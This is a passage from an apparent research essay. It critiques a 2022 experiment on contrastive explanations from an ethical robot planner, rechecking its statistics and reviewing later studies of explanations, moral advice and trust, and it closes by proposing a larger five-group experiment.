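There are at least two plausible reasons for this result. The lever case may be too easy for the contrast to matter. The robot can only pull the lever or refrain, so a reader who learns why one is permissible can guess much of what the contrastive version adds about the other. The participants also hadn't asked a question, and a reader who never expected the alternative may have little use for the extra information.

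### Checking the statistics

Some of the published figures do not fit together. The checks that follow are recalculations from those figures, not results from the paper.

The paper reports 245 final participants, but the six group sizes add up to 242. The 944 degrees of freedom in F(6, 944) support the smaller number, because six explanations and four options give 24 average ratings to estimate, and 242 × 4 − 24 = 944.

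The same calculation shows that the analysis treated the 968 ratings as if they came from 968 different people. The 2021 interface trial apparently did the same with its questionnaire answers. A standard analysis for repeated ratings would have (242 − 6) × 3 = 708 degrees of freedom for this test. The main result would almost certainly remain significant after this correction. Even if the reported F were four times too large, the corrected value would be about 8.4, which would almost never arise by chance.

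The paper reports some negative F values for comparisons between pairs of groups. F cannot be negative, because it is a ratio of two quantities that are never negative. These are probably mislabeled t values. A t value compares two averages and can have either sign, and the p-values beside these numbers fit t rather than F.

The two nearly significant results also call for some caution, because their p-values include no correction for the number of comparisons. Three principles and four options allow 12 comparisons between contrastive and non-contrastive explanations. If the contrast made no difference and the 12 comparisons were independent, at least one would still have a p-value of .07 or lower about 58 per cent of the time.

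But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Each group had about 40 people. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.63 standard deviations, which is a lot to expect from a sentence or two about the alternative.

### What the experiment can show

The main weakness of the design is that every participant received an explanation, so we don't know what they would have predicted without one. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) cites earlier research in which most people judged it wrong to push the man. A participant who ignored the explanation and assumed that the robot shared this view would therefore have predicted correctly in either the deontology or the do-no-harm group.

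Earlier research can't supply the missing baseline because the findings on what people expect of robots conflict. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Malle, Voiklis and colleagues found that people thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, but Komatsu and colleagues found that people applied the same norms to robots and humans.

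The experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdicts. Someone who learns that a robot would sacrifice one person to save five in the lever case may expect it to do the same in the footbridge case, whether or not the text mentions utilitarianism. A group that saw only the verdict on the lever case would also have been useful.

The footbridge case also cannot show whether people understood the difference between deontology and do-no-harm, since both forbid pushing. In addition, the deontology explanation of the lever case doesn't include the modeller's label for *push*, so participants had to rely on their own opinion of pushing. A correct prediction may therefore show only that they agreed with the modeller.

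The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that people form different expectations of a robot after reading a utilitarian explanation than after reading one of the other two. It is hard to say how well this carries over to the system in use, because the participants read fixed texts and could not ask about an alternative of their own, each plan had one action, and the test used a single pair of dilemmas, which some people will have seen before.

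### Later evidence on contrast

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested explanations of BDI agents, which are programs that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. The 104 participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group received contrastive explanations, another received full explanations listing every relevant factor, and the third received no explanations.

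Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median ratings for the two systems were 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, and 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. But people who had received no explanation gave medians of 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation was significantly better than that. In two of the six scenarios, people without an explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read a full one. Without the third group, the study would have looked like a clear success for contrastive explanations. (Winikoff excluded 27 people because their short and long answers about trust disagreed, which is a little risky in a study where trust is also an outcome.)

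It is also unclear whether the advantage over full explanations would carry over to the ethical system, because Winikoff's contrastive explanations leave out factors that don't bear on the question, while those in the 2022 experiment add a second plan. When Winikoff's agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen, the full explanation has six factors, but only two matter to somebody who asks why it didn't take a colleague's card. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated agents, the contrastive explanations stayed about the same length even when the full ones grew beyond ten factors. In the 2022 experiment, the contrastive explanations were longer than the full ones because of the second plan. If people liked Winikoff's explanations because they were short, the finding doesn't support using contrastive explanations in the ethical system. Tests with longer plans would be more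 likely to show a benefit, because there is more to filter out.

The choice of contrast also matters. In one scenario, the pancake robot explained why it had used a spatula rather than throwing the pancake into the air. People preferred the full explanation here, and Winikoff suspects that few of them had expected a throw. He recommends letting users state the alternative themselves, as the planning method does.

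*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people made decisions without help after reading explanations of an AI system's advice. The 628 participants chose exercises for other people, with or without advice from the system. Some read a one-sided explanation of the advice, and others read how the advice differed from what a person would probably have chosen. Those who read the contrast improved significantly more at making such decisions on their own. A contrast with a random alternative seemed to help less, but that difference was only marginally significant.

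The task had nothing to do with ethics, but it shows that contrast can improve people's performance, which may not be the same as improving how they rate an explanation. Winikoff describes a similar result from a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues. Contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary why-explanations, but they did make people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

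### How people respond to moral reasons

In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues ran an experiment on the footbridge case itself. The 1,269 people in their analysis read advice on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". These are the percentages of people who then judged it right to push the man:

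| Advice and source | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice one, moral advisor | 75 | 78 |
| Sacrifice one, ChatGPT | 70 | 77 |
| Do not sacrifice, moral advisor | 18 | 19 |
| Do not sacrifice, ChatGPT | 27 | 23 |

The verdict had a very large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from the argument. Yet among the people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had seen an argument rated the advice as more plausible on average (4.31 versus 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues think people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the decision and justify their judgment afterwards.

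This task differs from predicting a robot's verdict, and the old ChatGPT answers were not reasons extracted from a formal principle. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about evaluating moral explanations by asking people whether they find them convincing. It also makes the lack of a verdict-only group in the 2022 experiment look more serious.

People may also give up a judgment as easily as they adopted it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months in a training programme with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their answer. When the same adviser then recommended minimising civilian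 deaths, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer. Robot and human advisers had similar effects.

All the cadets received both recommendations in the same order, and no control group answered the question three times without advice. Some cadets may have changed their answer because they thought the researchers expected them to. Even so, the pattern resembles the railway conductor's change of mind after he switched principles. A test of understanding should therefore ask separately what the robot would permit and what the participant thinks is right.

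*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 people, on whether giving reasons restores trust after a robot does something people dislike. Justifications, which name the norms and values behind an action, reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations that only gave a reason for acting, even when people disagreed with what the robot had done. This suggests that the ethical system's explanations should also include what its principle protects.

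The effect may differ for the person the decision puts at risk. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students followed a virtual partner, either a soldier or a robot, through two simulated military missions. In each mission, an explosion went off just ahead of them. The partner later explained either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The average rating of the partner's benevolence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 5 after the sensor explanation, but fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after the route explanation. Ratings of the partner's ability recovered somewhat in both cases.

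The choice explanation is closer to a utilitarian answer because it describes a deliberate trade-off. The students understood it well enough to think less of their partner's goodwill. If the partner really does put speed before safety, a truthful explanation should arguably have that effect, so trust would be a poor measure of success here.

Two papers with the main title *When Robots Say No* are about robots that refuse a request. In one, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained itself, but it recovered better over time when the robot did. A single questionnaire straight after the refusal would not have shown this difference.

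In the other paper, *When Robots Say No* (2025), people read short scenarios in which someone gives a robot an unsafe command. They rated their trust at 2.84 out of 7 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with empathy and 6.20 when it refused constructively. The large gap is between complying and refusing, so it mostly reflects what the robot did. Trust differed by only 0.09 between the two refusals, which were worded differently.

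### A better test

A better experiment would compare at least five groups, all of which see the same plans:

- people who see only the robot's verdicts
- people who also read the reason for each verdict
- people who read the reasons and a fixed contrastive explanation
- people who question the system themselves
- people who read the questions and answers of somebody in the previous group

The last group is needed because live questioning changes the information users receive and also lets them choose it. If people who ask their own questions do better than people who read the same exchanges, the benefit comes from asking.

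Fouilhé and colleagues showed that a live test of this kind can be run online. After a video tutorial and up to ten minutes of practice, 131 people questioned the planning system through one of two interfaces. They earned £4.20 plus a bonus of up to £5, depending on how good their plan was. The researchers analysed only people who had used the explanation interface at least once. This filter would be a mistake in a study where one group has no explanation interface, because it would remove the least interested people from only the other group.

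The test cases should separate the principles from each other. Three made-up plans for Frank's care robot would do this. The table assumes that the lie leaves no lasting harm, and that the first two plans reach the best possible outcome:

| The robot's plan | Deontology | Do-no-harm | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lies to Frank to get him to exercise. | impermissible | permissible | permissible |
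| It shuts a door to keep Frank warm, which traps a neighbour's cat overnight. | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| It brings the newspaper but does not water the plants, although it could. | permissible | permissible | impermissible |

Each plan violates exactly one principle, so nobody could get all three right by assuming that the robot avoids anything unpleasant. Participants would need to see which actions and facts the modeller had labelled as bad, or they would again be guessing the labels. The researchers should also ask participants for their own moral judgments before showing them any explanation, to find out how often a correct prediction just reflects the participant's own opinion.

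These decisions should be part of plans with perhaps a dozen actions, most of them harmless, because a one-action plan wouldn't test whether participants can find the step that matters. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) contains materials for a related task, in which people watch two AI agents in a simulated rescue and choose an agent's next move "according to the explanation". For the ethical system, it would be better to ask what the robot will actually permit, because if participants answered according to the explanation, someone who had read a wrong one carefully would get full marks.

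Prediction alone would not show whether people can notice when the system is wrong, so the test should include deliberate errors. Some useful ones would be:

- an action with the wrong moral label
- a verdict that doesn't follow from the principle
- an explanation that mentions one harm and omits another
- an alternative plan that follows the user's suggestion in a needlessly harmful way

Half of the explanations should be correct. Otherwise, a participant could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. Two existing studies could serve as models. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure how accurately 70 people, 37 of whom received explanations, recognised the causes of an agent's failures. The trial treated satisfaction, trust and mental effort as separate questions. In one of the planning studies in *Explainable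 Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people judged whether a robot's route was valid and as short as possible, and the payment scheme discouraged wrong answers. Most people judged correctly.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the one from 2022. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, it would need about 175 people in each of the five groups, or 875 in all, and more with a correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis should account for each person answering many questions. A second round of predictions a few weeks later would show whether people had learned how the robot judges plans or had only remembered the wording. At least some participants should be people who might have to approve such plans, such as care workers, because online volunteers are not responsible for a patient who could be harmed by an error they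 miss.
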